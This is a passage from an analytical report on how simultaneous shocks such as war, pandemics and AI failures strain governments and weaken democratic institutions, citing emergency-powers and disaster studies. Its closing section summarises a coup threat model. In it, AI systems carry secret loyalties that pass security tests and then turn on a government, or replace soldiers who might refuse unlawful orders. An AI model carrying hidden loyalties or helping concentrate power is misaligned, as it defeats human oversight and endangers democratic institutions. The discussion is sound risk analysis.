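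If a war raises the number of cases from 6 a day to 8, a decision takes 0.5 days, 0.25 more than before. If instead an epidemic makes some staff ill and cuts capacity from 10 cases a day to 8.5, a decision takes 0.4 days, 0.15 more than before. With both shocks, the formula gives 1/(8.5 − 8) = 2 days. That is about three times the 0.65 days a decision would take if the two delays simply added up, so the shocks are a compound catastrophe for this office.

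Real offices can do better than the model because they use triage. If 3 of the 9 daily cases are urgent and staff drop everything else when one arrives, the urgent cases take about 0.14 days and the rest about 1.4 days. Triage works only if somebody recognises the urgent cases immediately, and it can leave routine work undone for months. In a long crisis, that work may include answering auditors and opposition legislators.

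Delegation also shortens delays. If a second, equally capable office takes half of the 9 cases, each decision takes about 0.18 days, but the two offices may issue contradictory orders. The model describes long-run averages, so a surge that lasts a few days would cause less delay than the formula suggests. People under pressure also work faster for a while, usually with more mistakes. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why the last of the spare capacity matters so much than for predicting actual delays.

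### Brexit planning and the pandemic

Britain tested its plans for an influenza pandemic in a 2016 simulation, Exercise Cygnus, and drew 22 lessons from it. From 2018 officials also had to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, in Operation Yellowhammer. The National Audit Office found that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated emergency planning, assigned 56 of its 94 full-time equivalent staff to this work. In January 2019 the unit paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential tasks.

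According to Reed's *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the health department slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 pieces of work on pandemics, including plans for care homes. The board overseeing preparations for pandemic flu did not meet for a year. In Northern Ireland, officials stopped updating their plans for a surge in patients and had not resumed when Covid-19 arrived. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete across the UK.

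The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the work was already badly behind schedule before Brexit planning interrupted it, and would have been late "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not". Yellowhammer was an extreme example of a long-running shortage of capacity. One official told the Inquiry that at least 32 emergencies had forced the Cabinet Office to rearrange its priorities since 2009.

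The no-deal work also had benefits. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said it had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. Michael Gove, another minister, agreed. The Inquiry also heard that officials understood supply chains better and had larger stocks of critical medicines. Both men belonged to the government that had made these choices and so had reason to defend them, but the National Audit Office independently found "significant benefits" for the pandemic response.

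These findings are compatible. Blocked ports and a pandemic can both interrupt supplies of medicine, so preparing for one helped with the other. But a larger stockpile and a better map of supply chains couldn't help anyone work out how to protect a care home. The 15,000 extra staff were also available in March 2020 only because the feared disruption, such as lorries stuck at Dover, never came. The case is therefore good evidence that preparations compete with each other, but it can't show how Britain would have coped with both emergencies at once.

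### Hurricane season during Covid-19

FEMA had to manage two emergencies in 2021, the pandemic and the hurricane season. That spring, its staff were running vaccination sites across the United States. Roll Call (2021) reported that 77% of them were already deployed about five weeks before the hurricane season began. The agency had been similarly stretched in 2017, but that was a year when three Category 4 hurricanes made landfall.

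Overwork seems to have reduced FEMA's capacity for later disasters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA was 35% short of the staff it needed, or more than 6,000 people (Government Executive, 2023). The GAO blamed the growing number of disasters and the year-round workload caused by Covid-19. Public assistance staffing had fallen from full strength before the pandemic to 55%. In separate testimony, the GAO said that many responders had declined deployments because of burnout or severe conditions in the field. The queue model misses this loss of capacity because it treats capacity as fixed.

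These figures don't measure how well FEMA helped disaster victims, and an exhausted agency can still do its job. The pandemic was also not the only cause, since the GAO had found workforce problems at FEMA for years. In 2024, hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the Southeast less than two weeks apart, according to GAO (2026). An earlier GAO report on those hurricanes and the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires again listed overlapping disasters, too few staff and undertrained temporary responders among FEMA's problems.

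### How Ukraine kept working

When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Ukraine was already dealing with two outbreaks. A wave of Covid-19 had peaked earlier that month, and health workers had just begun a vaccination campaign against polio, which had paralysed a child the previous autumn. The state still paid pensions, ran trains and collected taxes in most of the country. Health workers resumed the polio campaign during the war, and WHO declared the outbreak over in September 2023.

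Part of the explanation is that Ukraine could reuse systems it had built for the epidemic. Before the invasion, the government used its Diia app to pay people 1,000 hryvnias for getting vaccinated against Covid-19. Within weeks of the invasion, it used the same scheme to pay 6,500 hryvnias to people who had lost work in areas of fighting. Parliament also changed the law a week before the invasion to let ministries keep data in commercial cloud services. The ministries soon moved important records to servers abroad, out of reach of missiles.

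Delegation also helped. Reforms that began in 2014 had given municipalities more money and authority, so a mayor could open shelters or organise food deliveries without waiting for Kyiv. But municipalities could not have paid for the war. Foreign governments and international lenders covered much of the budget, providing more than $30 billion in 2022 alone. Ukraine's neighbours were at peace, and most had passed the worst of the pandemic.

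Ukraine shows that a state can survive war and an epidemic together, but it had unusually generous help. Its record on Covid-19 is hard to judge because testing collapsed after the invasion and nobody knows how many people died of the disease. Ukraine also shows that a government can keep working without facing voters, because martial law barred national elections there.

### An AI incident on top

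The Irish health service has faced a combination of shocks close to the kind this report considers. On 14 May 2021, while the country was still responding to Covid-19, criminals attacked the service's computers with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The service switched off all its computer systems and disconnected from the internet. Doctors and nurses immediately lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, according to O'Grady, in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*. *A resilient workforce*, a study of how health workers responded, treats the attack as a significant shock on top of the pandemic.

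Ireland's response to the cyberattack relied on people and places outside the health service. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that private hospitals were of major importance during the attack and its aftermath. The National Cyber Security Centre had only about 25 staff at the time, and the army sent specialists to help. The attack was an ordinary crime, not an AI incident, but if an AI system malfunctioned, officials would face the same choice between continuing to use a system they no longer trusted and trying to manage without it.

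If Ireland had been at war, its army would have needed those specialists. Suppose a country has 400 people who can clear an intruder from a large network or work out what a faulty AI system has changed. An AI system used throughout the economy starts to corrupt records. Hospitals need 120 of these people, banks and other firms 200, and ministries 80, which takes all 400. If the army has already taken 150 of them for a war, more than a third of the need goes unmet, and firms can probably outbid hospitals for those who are left.

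After a storm, power companies borrow repair crews from regions it missed. A government would find it much harder to borrow specialists after a failure in an AI system used worldwide, because other countries would need their own specialists in the same week.

Switching off the system also causes delays. Suppose the office in the queue example settles 10 cases a day with AI and 7 without it. In peacetime, with 6 new cases a day, officials can switch off the AI and decisions will take a day instead of a quarter of a day. In wartime, with 8 new cases a day, the backlog grows by about one case every day the AI is off. The war therefore gives officials a strong reason to keep using a system they suspect is dangerous.

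Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can control a harmful AI process only if they can interrupt it while essential functions continue. The fallback that keeps those functions running has to be independent of whatever has failed. A second copy of the same AI model might keep a tax office open during a power cut, but it would probably share any defect in the first copy, and officials would have to shut it down too. A paper register would avoid that defect but would need clerks to run it.

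*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) rates 13 government capabilities against different kinds of AI crisis. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI require 12 of the 13 at once and depend heavily on capabilities that a government can't improvise. Existing institutions can handle more of a biological or cyber crisis. If each of the 12 capabilities is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of having all 12 is about 54%. If a war reduces each to 90%, that chance falls to about 28%.

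That calculation depends on the paper's strict rule that the whole response fails if one indispensable capability is missing. In practice, a partial response might still prevent much of the harm. The ratings are also judgements, and they cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the paper's full list. Still, small losses across many parts of a government can do more damage than is apparent when each department reports only its own losses.

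### When crises build capacity

Over a longer period, crises have often made states stronger. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975) that "war made the state, and the state made war". Britain introduced its first income tax in 1799 to pay for a war against France. In the United States, the number of people paying federal income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to about 43 million in 1945. In 1943 Congress required employers to deduct the tax from wages, and this continued after the war.

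In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson argue that rulers are more likely to build a tax administration if they expect to need revenue for something every group wants, such as defence against an invader. Building one costs money now, while the benefits come later. They found that countries that have fought more years of external war tend to raise more tax. By the same logic, a civil war gives rulers less reason to build a tax administration, because their rivals might end up controlling it.

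The pattern partly reflects which states survived, since most of the states that war destroyed are missing from modern tax data. Tilly counted some five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. Some states also survived their wars without growing stronger. Miguel Centeno argues in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that Latin American governments paid for their nineteenth-century wars largely with loans and customs duties, so the wars left them with debts instead of strong administrations.

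Epidemics can also build capacity. Britain entered the pandemic with a system that could trace the contacts of a few hundred patients at most, and had to build mass testing and tracing from nothing, at enormous cost. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants governments to maintain the basic structure so that they can restore mass testing and tracing quickly. A state can lose such capacity within a few years if nobody pays for it after the emergency.

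A crisis is more likely to strengthen a state when it lasts for years, when most people agree on what the state should do, and when lenders or allies pay the bills while the government sets up new offices. If two shocks require the same kind of response, what officials build for the first can help with the second, as in Ukraine. Overload is more likely when the shocks come quickly, when they leave administrators unable to work, when they require the same few specialists, or when every neighbouring country is also in crisis.

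Simultaneous shocks can overload a government and also lead it to build new capacity, but the overload usually comes first. Britain, for example, began deducting income tax from most workers' wages in 1944, in the fifth year of the Second World War. Capacity that takes years to build would come too late for an electoral commission that loses its voter register three weeks before a vote.

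## Do emergencies weaken democratic institutions?

If an electoral commission can't repair its register before the vote, the government may ask parliament for more time, and perhaps more power. Most constitutions provide for this. About 70% of countries had constitutional emergency provisions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90% had them by 2000, according to *Contracting for Catastrophe*. The grounds for using them have also expanded.

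Whether an emergency weakens democracy seems to depend heavily on why it was declared. Democracy tends to decline when governments declare emergencies over armed conflict or mass protests, but mostly doesn't when the cause is a flood or an earthquake. Storms on small islands look like an exception.

### How an emergency shifts power

A state of emergency usually moves power from parliament and the courts to the executive, and it restricts citizens' rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, describe four extra powers that constitutions commonly grant the executive: dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, overriding private property and censoring the media. These powers can serve a legitimate purpose. Rescuers in a flood, for example, may need someone's boat before parliament has time to debate it. But a government that can dissolve parliament can also remove the legislators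 who would scrutinize its use of emergency powers.

A government can sometimes avoid parliamentary oversight without dissolving parliament. In March 2020 the Serbian government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, and four days later it declared a state of emergency over Covid-19. The constitution required parliament to confirm the emergency, but the government argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting, according to *This time is different?* (2021), also by Bjørnskov and Voigt. Courts in Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended their work. Closing courts protects judges and lawyers from infection but leaves nobody to hear challenges to the emergency measures.

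A ban on crowds slows a virus, but it also stops protest marches. Limits on speech are harder to justify on health grounds, because people need to know where an outbreak is and how to avoid it. In 2020 the South African government prevented epidemiologists from commenting on Covid-19 unless they first coordinated with a national institute. The rule may have reduced confusion, but it also made it harder for the public to hear from experts who disagreed with official policy.

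Postponing an election keeps the current government in office, whatever the motive. It can still be the fairer choice if half the voters are displaced or in quarantine. Whether a delay is fair depends largely on whether the opposition agrees to it and whether there is a new date.

Public opinion often makes it easier for governments to expand their powers in an emergency. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1970 that sudden international crises temporarily raise an American president's approval, which he called the "rally round the flag" effect. In September 2001, George W. Bush's approval rose from about 50% to 90% within two weeks of the terrorist attacks. Less than seven weeks after the attacks, the Senate voted 98 to 1 to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. A law passed during a rally may remain in force after the rally fades. Bol and colleagues found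 a similar effect in Western Europe in 2020, when lockdowns increased support for the parties in power. The lockdowns also increased satisfaction with democracy, so a rally doesn't necessarily mean that voters want a strongman.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that the American government grew in each major crisis and shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would otherwise have had. He calls this pattern a "ratchet". People demand action in a crisis, and officials take on new powers. When the crisis ends, the new agencies have staff and clients who want to keep them, courts have accepted the powers, and the public has grown used to them. The next crisis then begins with a larger and more powerful government.

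Higgs was writing mainly about the government's control of the economy, and a large government can be as democratic as a small one. Emergency powers also don't always last. Britain introduced identity cards as a wartime measure in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, after a motorist refused to show his to a policeman and fought the case in court. The ratchet most threatens democracy when the government can use the surviving powers against the opposition. Turkey ended a two-year state of emergency in July 2018, and within days its parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

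An organisation created during an emergency may outlast the emergency laws. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might damage democracy, and tentatively concludes that a larger repressive apparatus and populist politics matter more than emergency powers. A new police unit can keep watching journalists long after the decree that created it expires. A ruler needs people to staff such a unit and carry out its orders, unless AI can do their work.

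### Do emergencies cause the decline?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examines 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative. If the chance of erosion in a normal year were 4%, for example, it would be 7% under an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

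*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), an earlier edition of Lührmann and Rooney's paper, put the figure at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect depends partly on how they analysed the data. They explained their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They used ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which asks thousands of experts to assess their countries' institutions. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Lührmann and Rooney compared these cases with records of emergencies, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy eventually collapsed 86% of the time.

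The researchers were careful to write that emergencies "coincide with" democratic decline, not that they cause it. In the first edition, they compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. If emergencies are only a symptom, they are declared by leaders who already want to dismantle democracy, and democracy would have declined anyway.

Leaders who want to weaken parliament and the courts may declare emergencies more often than other leaders, which could explain all of the 75% increase in the risk of democratic decline that Lührmann and Rooney found under emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 democracies have such leaders. Half of these 20 declare an emergency, compared with a quarter of the other 80. Democracy declines in 20% of the countries with such leaders and 2% of the others, whether or not there is an emergency.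 Then 30 countries have an emergency, and on average 2.4 of them decline, or 8%. Of the 70 countries without one, 3.2 decline, or about 4.6%. Decline is therefore 75% more likely in the countries with an emergency, although emergencies have no effect in this example.

Individual cases suggest that emergencies often speed up a democratic decline that has already begun. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding*, the Hungarian parliament passed a law on 30 March 2020 that let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree with no end date and threatened up to five years in prison for some reporting about Covid-19. But the Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid slide towards autocracy from 2010, when Orbán's party came to power, a decade before the pandemic.

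In Turkey, too, democracy was in trouble before the failed coup of 2016, but the emergency that followed probably did much further harm. President Erdoğan's government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil society groups. It would have struggled to do this so quickly if each step had required an ordinary law or a court hearing.

The effect on democratic institutions may also depend on why an emergency was declared. In *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) found that emergencies over armed conflict or mass protests were associated with declines in democratic institutions, and those over natural disasters with improvements. Emergencies over terrorist attacks had no detectable effect. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a study of established democracies, Peltz similarly found declines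 after emergencies over domestic man-made events but not after those over disasters.

The damage seems to depend partly on why the extra powers were granted, which suggests that the powers alone don't cause it. Wars and unrest can damage democracy with or without a decree, so the fighting may explain part of the difference between these emergencies and natural disasters. Leaders can also invent or exaggerate a political threat more easily than an earthquake. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Governments that break the constitution to declare an emergency probably had little respect for it beforehand.

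In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt looked at constitutions, which usually predate both the disaster and the leader. They scored six features of each constitution from 0 to 1, three on how easily a government can declare an emergency and three on what it can do once it has declared one. They studied up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using only years in which a natural disaster affected at least one person in a thousand.

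Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disasters killed more people, after allowing for the number affected, in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power. They had expected stronger powers to save lives. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possibility is that countries with powerful executives also have worse hospitals or flimsier buildings in ways the data don't capture. Either way, the study doesn't support the idea that a government needs sweeping powers to cope with a disaster.

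### Storms and floods

Storms offer a better test of cause and effect because leaders cannot cause them. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) uses data on 47 island countries from 1950 to 2020. Twelve of them, including Iceland and Singapore, had no major storm in that time. The paper uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares how democracy changed on islands after a storm with how it changed over the same period on islands without one. It measures democracy with the Polity2 score, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy).

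A year with a major storm lowered the score by 0.69 points the following year, or about 3.5% of the scale. The fall was 4.25% with a different measure, based on the number of storms and their wind speed, pressure and path. Scores showed almost no trend before storms and stayed lower for a few years afterwards. Rahman and colleagues found no such effect in coastal or landlocked countries, where a storm usually hits only part of the territory.

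They explain the result as a bargain. People might revolt if the government leaves them without help after a storm. A government that provides generous relief can restrict political rights at the same time, because citizens who depend on the relief are less likely to resist. Foreign disaster aid can help pay for the relief. The data fit this account reasonably well: political rights shrank after major storms, but coups and early elections did not become more common.

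One historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. Three and a half weeks later, a hurricane struck Santo Domingo and killed about 2,000 people. Trujillo organised relief quickly and imposed martial law, which lasted until 1934. By then he had silenced the opposition. But he had already used violence to win the presidency, so the storm at most made his plans easier to carry out.

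The storm study largely avoids the problem that leaders choose when to declare an emergency, but its result depends on statistical adjustments. The islands' average score was almost the same in years with storms (4.72) as in years without them (4.68), and the effect appears only after adjusting for factors such as each country's permanent characteristics and long-term trend. These adjustments are sensible because the islands differ greatly, but they make the result depend on correctly estimating how democracy would have developed without the storm.

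Rydén and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they studied natural disasters of all kinds in 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. In years with at least one disaster, countries scored 0.013 higher for electoral democracy and 0.021 higher for freedom of expression, on scales from 0 to 1. These gains are small and don't last. Rydén and colleagues think disasters expose incompetence and bring citizens together to help one another, as happened in Mexico after the 1985 earthquake. The ruling party there eventually had to recognise opposition groups that had become important to the recovery. Economic crises have also sometimes led to democratic openings.

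Their result for emergencies is harder to believe. Declaring an emergency over a natural disaster was associated with an increase of 0.219 in electoral democracy, about seventeen times the increase associated with a disaster. A declaration is unlikely to have such a large effect. Governments may instead start to follow the legal procedure for declaring emergencies after their countries become more democratic.

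The two studies could both be right. Rydén and colleagues mainly measured what happened in the year of the disaster, while Rahman and colleagues measured the following year, so a brief opening might come before a crackdown. Scale could also matter. A flood in one province of a large country doesn't affect most voters, journalists and officials, but a hurricane can hit nearly everyone on a small island. A severe pandemic or a war for survival can also affect nearly everyone, which is a reason to take the island result seriously even though it is small.

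### The pandemic and democracy

Covid-19 gave researchers a rare chance to compare governments facing the same threat at the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that political incentives largely explain which governments did so.

Some governments took emergency measures without needing to declare a state of emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees, and India's government imposed a strict national lockdown without involving parliament. These cases look like normal government in any study that measures emergencies by counting declarations.

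V-Dem's index of pandemic violations, described in *COVID-19 and democracy*, measures how far governments broke democratic and human rights standards in their response to the virus, whatever the legal basis for their actions. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 44 states had committed major violations by July 2021, and 30 of these were autocracies. Of the 30 countries with only minor violations, 22 were democracies. In the second quarter of 2021, 83 states had no violations or only minor ones, up from 48 a year earlier. Courts and parliaments in many democracies had pushed governments to weaken or withdraw emergency measures.

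Elections also recovered from the pandemic's disruption. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, but about twice as many took place on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. In the worst month, April 2020, only four elections went ahead as planned. No democracy postponed an election in the first eight months of 2020 without agreeing on a new date.

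This is fairly reassuring, but a country can comply with the pandemic standards and still lose its democracy. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* treats the severe declines of 2021 in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia as unrelated to the virus. That is doubtful for Tunisia, where President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021 under an emergency article of the constitution. He did so during the country's deadliest wave of Covid-19, after protests that were partly about the government's response to it. The pandemic had made parliament less popular and given Saied an excuse to suspend it, though it did not force him to.

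The longer trend is worse. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Democracy was declining in 44 countries, up from 12 in 2005, and improving in only 18. In the United States, the legislature's ability to constrain the executive fell by a third on V-Dem's scale in one year, although the quality of elections remained stable.

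Covid-19 can't explain most of this decline. The average country's democracy score peaked in 2012, and the score weighted by population peaked in 2003. Simply comparing democracy before and after 2020 would attribute to the virus a decline that was already under way. Governments also have many ways to weaken democracy without an emergency. The most common is media censorship, which 32 of the 44 declining countries use.

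### Athens and Weimar Germany

The history of Athens seems to show that war and disease together can destroy a democracy. Plague struck the city in 430 BC, in the second year of the Peloponnesian War against Sparta. It returned over several years and killed a large part of the population, perhaps a quarter or more. The historian Thucydides, who caught the disease and survived, wrote that people stopped fearing the law because they did not expect to live long enough for a trial. In 411 BC a group of oligarchs, the Four Hundred, took control of the city.

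Athenian democracy worked for most of the nineteen years between these events. In 430 BC the citizens removed their leading general, Pericles, from office and fined him, then elected him again the following year. The more immediate cause of the coup was the destruction of an Athenian expedition to Sicily in 413 BC. The city was short of money and ships, and the conspirators told citizens that Persia would help only if Athens gave up its democracy. The Four Hundred ruled for about four months, and full democracy returned in 410 BC.

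The plague may still have contributed by killing citizens and soldiers, which made the later defeat harder to survive. But there is no way to tell what would have happened without it, so Athens is weak evidence for a compound catastrophe.

The influenza pandemic peaked in Germany in autumn 1918, as the country was losing the First World War, and the Nazis came to power 14 years later. In *Pandemics Change Cities* (2020), the economist Kristian Blickle found that German cities with more influenza deaths gave a larger share of their votes to extremist parties in 1932 and 1933. The pattern remained after he controlled for wages, unemployment and population changes due to the war.

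In *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany* (2023), Bauernschuster and colleagues found no support for the theory that influenza deaths pushed voters towards extremes. They used election results from 1893 to 1933, so they could see how each constituency had voted before the pandemic. Places with more influenza deaths shifted towards left-wing parties, perhaps because voters had begun to care more about public health.

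The second study is more convincing because it compares each place with its own past, but neither could show that influenza caused the republic to collapse. Both compare hard-hit places with others, which leaves out anything that affected the whole country. The Nazis also won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, a decade after the pandemic, and 37% in July 1932, after mass unemployment had set in.

Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures and suspend basic rights. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it more than a hundred times, often to defend the republic against uprisings. From 1930 his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used it to support governments that had no majority in parliament. In February 1933, after a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties, and it remained in force until the Nazi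 regime fell in 1945. The two presidents used the same article for very different ends, so its wording alone can't explain the decline of German democracy.

### Can a democracy vote during a war?

The United States held congressional elections in November 1918, during a severe influenza epidemic and six days before the armistice in the First World War. Many cities had banned public meetings, so candidates campaigned largely by letter and through newspapers, and turnout was low. President Wilson had asked voters to support his party as a sign of unity, but it lost both houses of Congress. Germany elected a national assembly in January 1919, two months after its defeat, and more than 80% of voters took part.

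Britain postponed general elections in both world wars. Parliament had to pass a law each time it extended its own term, and it could still remove a prime minister. Neville Chamberlain resigned in May 1940 after a debate on the failed campaign in Norway. Voters rallied behind his successor, Winston Churchill, during the war, but they voted his party out in July 1945, after victory in Europe.

Elections held during an emergency can still be unfair. Before Canada's 1917 election, parliament gave the vote to soldiers' female relatives, who were likely to support the government's conscription plan. It also took the vote away from many citizens born in enemy countries, who were likely to oppose the plan. Postponing the election with the opposition's consent might have done less damage.

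The United States and Britain also had advantages that many other countries lack. No foreign army occupied territory where their citizens needed to vote, and both had long-established legislatures. Lists of successful wartime elections leave out democracies that lost a war and ceased to exist.

Ukraine has faced much harder conditions since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Its martial law legislation prohibits national elections, and its constitution extends parliament's term until martial law ends, so the parliamentary election due in October 2023 and the presidential election due in March 2024 did not take place. Elections would also have been hard to hold, because Russia occupied about a fifth of the country, millions of voters had fled abroad, hundreds of thousands of soldiers were at the front, and polling stations would have been easy targets for missiles. Russia has called President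 Zelensky illegitimate because his five-year term ran out in May 2024, but the constitution keeps a president in office until a successor takes over.

The legal position doesn't remove the danger, because a president who can't lose an election has less reason to listen. Ukraine's parliament can object when martial law comes up for renewal every 90 days, but it has approved the renewals by large majorities. Protest has worked better. In July 2025 parliament passed a law that put two anti-corruption agencies under the control of the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates. Crowds gathered in Kyiv and other cities despite martial law, European governments complained, and parliament restored the agencies' independence within about ten days. Nord and colleagues still list Ukraine among the countries whose democracy has declined over the past two decades, which include many years before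 the invasion.

### When two shocks overlap

Almost all the statistical evidence concerns one shock at a time. To find out whether a pandemic and a war do more damage together, researchers would need to estimate something like

change in democracy = *b*₁*P* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃*PW*

where *P* is 1 if there is a pandemic and 0 if not, and *W* does the same for war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic alone lowers a country's score by 2 points, a war alone lowers it by 5, and both together lower it by 10. Then *b*₃ is −3, the extra harm from the overlap. None of the studies above estimates this term. Lührmann and Rooney compare democracies under an emergency with democracies that aren't, so an emergency over two shocks isn't distinguished from an emergency over one.

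The disaster studies come closest to testing whether emergencies do more harm together, because they count how many disasters struck in the same year. Among countries with at least one disaster, Rydén and colleagues found that additional disasters were associated with slightly more freedom of expression and no clear change in elections. Rahman and colleagues estimated that each additional storm lowered an island's Polity2 score by 0.25 points. But their model assumes that every storm has the same effect, so they couldn't detect whether storms did extra harm when several struck in the same year. We also can't infer much about a war during a pandemic from the effects of two floods in one year.

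Hungary shows one way a second crisis can prolong emergency powers. In May 2022, when the government's pandemic emergency was about to expire, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country, and Orbán immediately declared one over Ukraine. This let him keep issuing decrees after the original reason for them had gone. Higgs's ratchet depends on officials keeping their powers after a crisis ends, but if a second crisis follows, they don't have to justify keeping them in normal times.

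In Ethiopia, the response to the pandemic helped to bring about a war. The government postponed the August 2020 national election because of Covid-19 and at first set no new date. Leaders in the northern region of Tigray called the extension of the government's term unconstitutional and held their own regional election in September. The federal government declared that vote void, and in November war broke out between the federal government and Tigray's leaders. The two sides had been rivals for years and might have fought anyway, but the postponement turned their rivalry into a dispute over who had the right to govern.

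Armenia, by contrast, held an election within a year of going to war. It was under Covid-19 restrictions when war with Azerbaijan began in September 2020, and the government imposed martial law, which limited protests and criticism in the press. Armenia lost the war within seven weeks, and crowds demanded that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan resign. He agreed to an early election in June 2021 and won it. International observers judged the election competitive and generally well run. Holding it was much easier than it would have been in Ukraine, because the war was short and left most of Armenia unoccupied.

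These three countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what the overlap added. Few democracies have fought a major war on their own territory during a pandemic, so even a careful statistical study would have only a handful of cases to estimate *b*₃ from.

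## What does AI change about an emergency?

Every government in those studies needed people to carry out its emergency orders, for example by guarding parliament or arresting journalists, and those people could refuse. If AI systems could do this work, past emergencies would be a worse guide to future ones. AI could also leave a government dependent on a few companies, make the cause of a disaster harder to establish, and spread false reports when the public most needs accurate information. But it could help an overstretched government keep working.

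### Orders that nobody can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, claiming he had to protect the country from North Korea and "anti-state" forces. He sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, but that he had not carried out the order. Within three hours, 190 legislators had got into the building and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed his failure partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

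Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three routes to a coup. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to them. The head of an AI project could give AI systems secret loyalties, for example in military robots that pass their security tests and turn on the government after the army deploys them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design to gain power until they could seize full control. Davidson and colleagues think a single person might be able to carry out a coup, even in an established democracy.

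A war would provide a good pretext for the first route. A losing army wants new weapons quickly, and few people will insist on a slow review of who can command those weapons. An epidemic provides a less alarming reason, since machines don't fall ill. During Tunisia's lockdown in 2020, the interior ministry sent robots to patrol the streets of Tunis and question people outside. Police officers controlled the robots remotely, so each robot still needed a person who could refuse to carry out an order. The ministry could have justified autonomous robots on the same health grounds, and they would have required far fewer officers.

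A plotter could make a coup more likely to succeed by automating only part of the army. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has a 70% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is about 3%. If AI replaces eight of them, the chance that the other two obey is 49%. Real commanders watch one another, so they are more likely to obey or refuse together than this calculation assumes, but needing fewer people to agree still helps the plotter.

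Human refusal is also less reliable than the South Korean case suggests. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but China's leaders replaced him and his army took part in the crackdown. Machines, meanwhile, need fuel, repairs and ammunition, so technicians could stop them by going on strike. Davidson and colleagues' argument is strongest for AI that can also do all of this supporting work, and no army has yet shown that it can do that work without people.

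Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders. A refusal trained into every copy of a model might be harder to get around than one general's refusal, since a ruler can dismiss the general. But somebody has to decide what the model will refuse, and in 2026 this question led to a legal battle between the US government and one of its suppliers.

### A supplier that sets limits

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first AI company cleared for classified work. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's condition for their own models, according to KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026).

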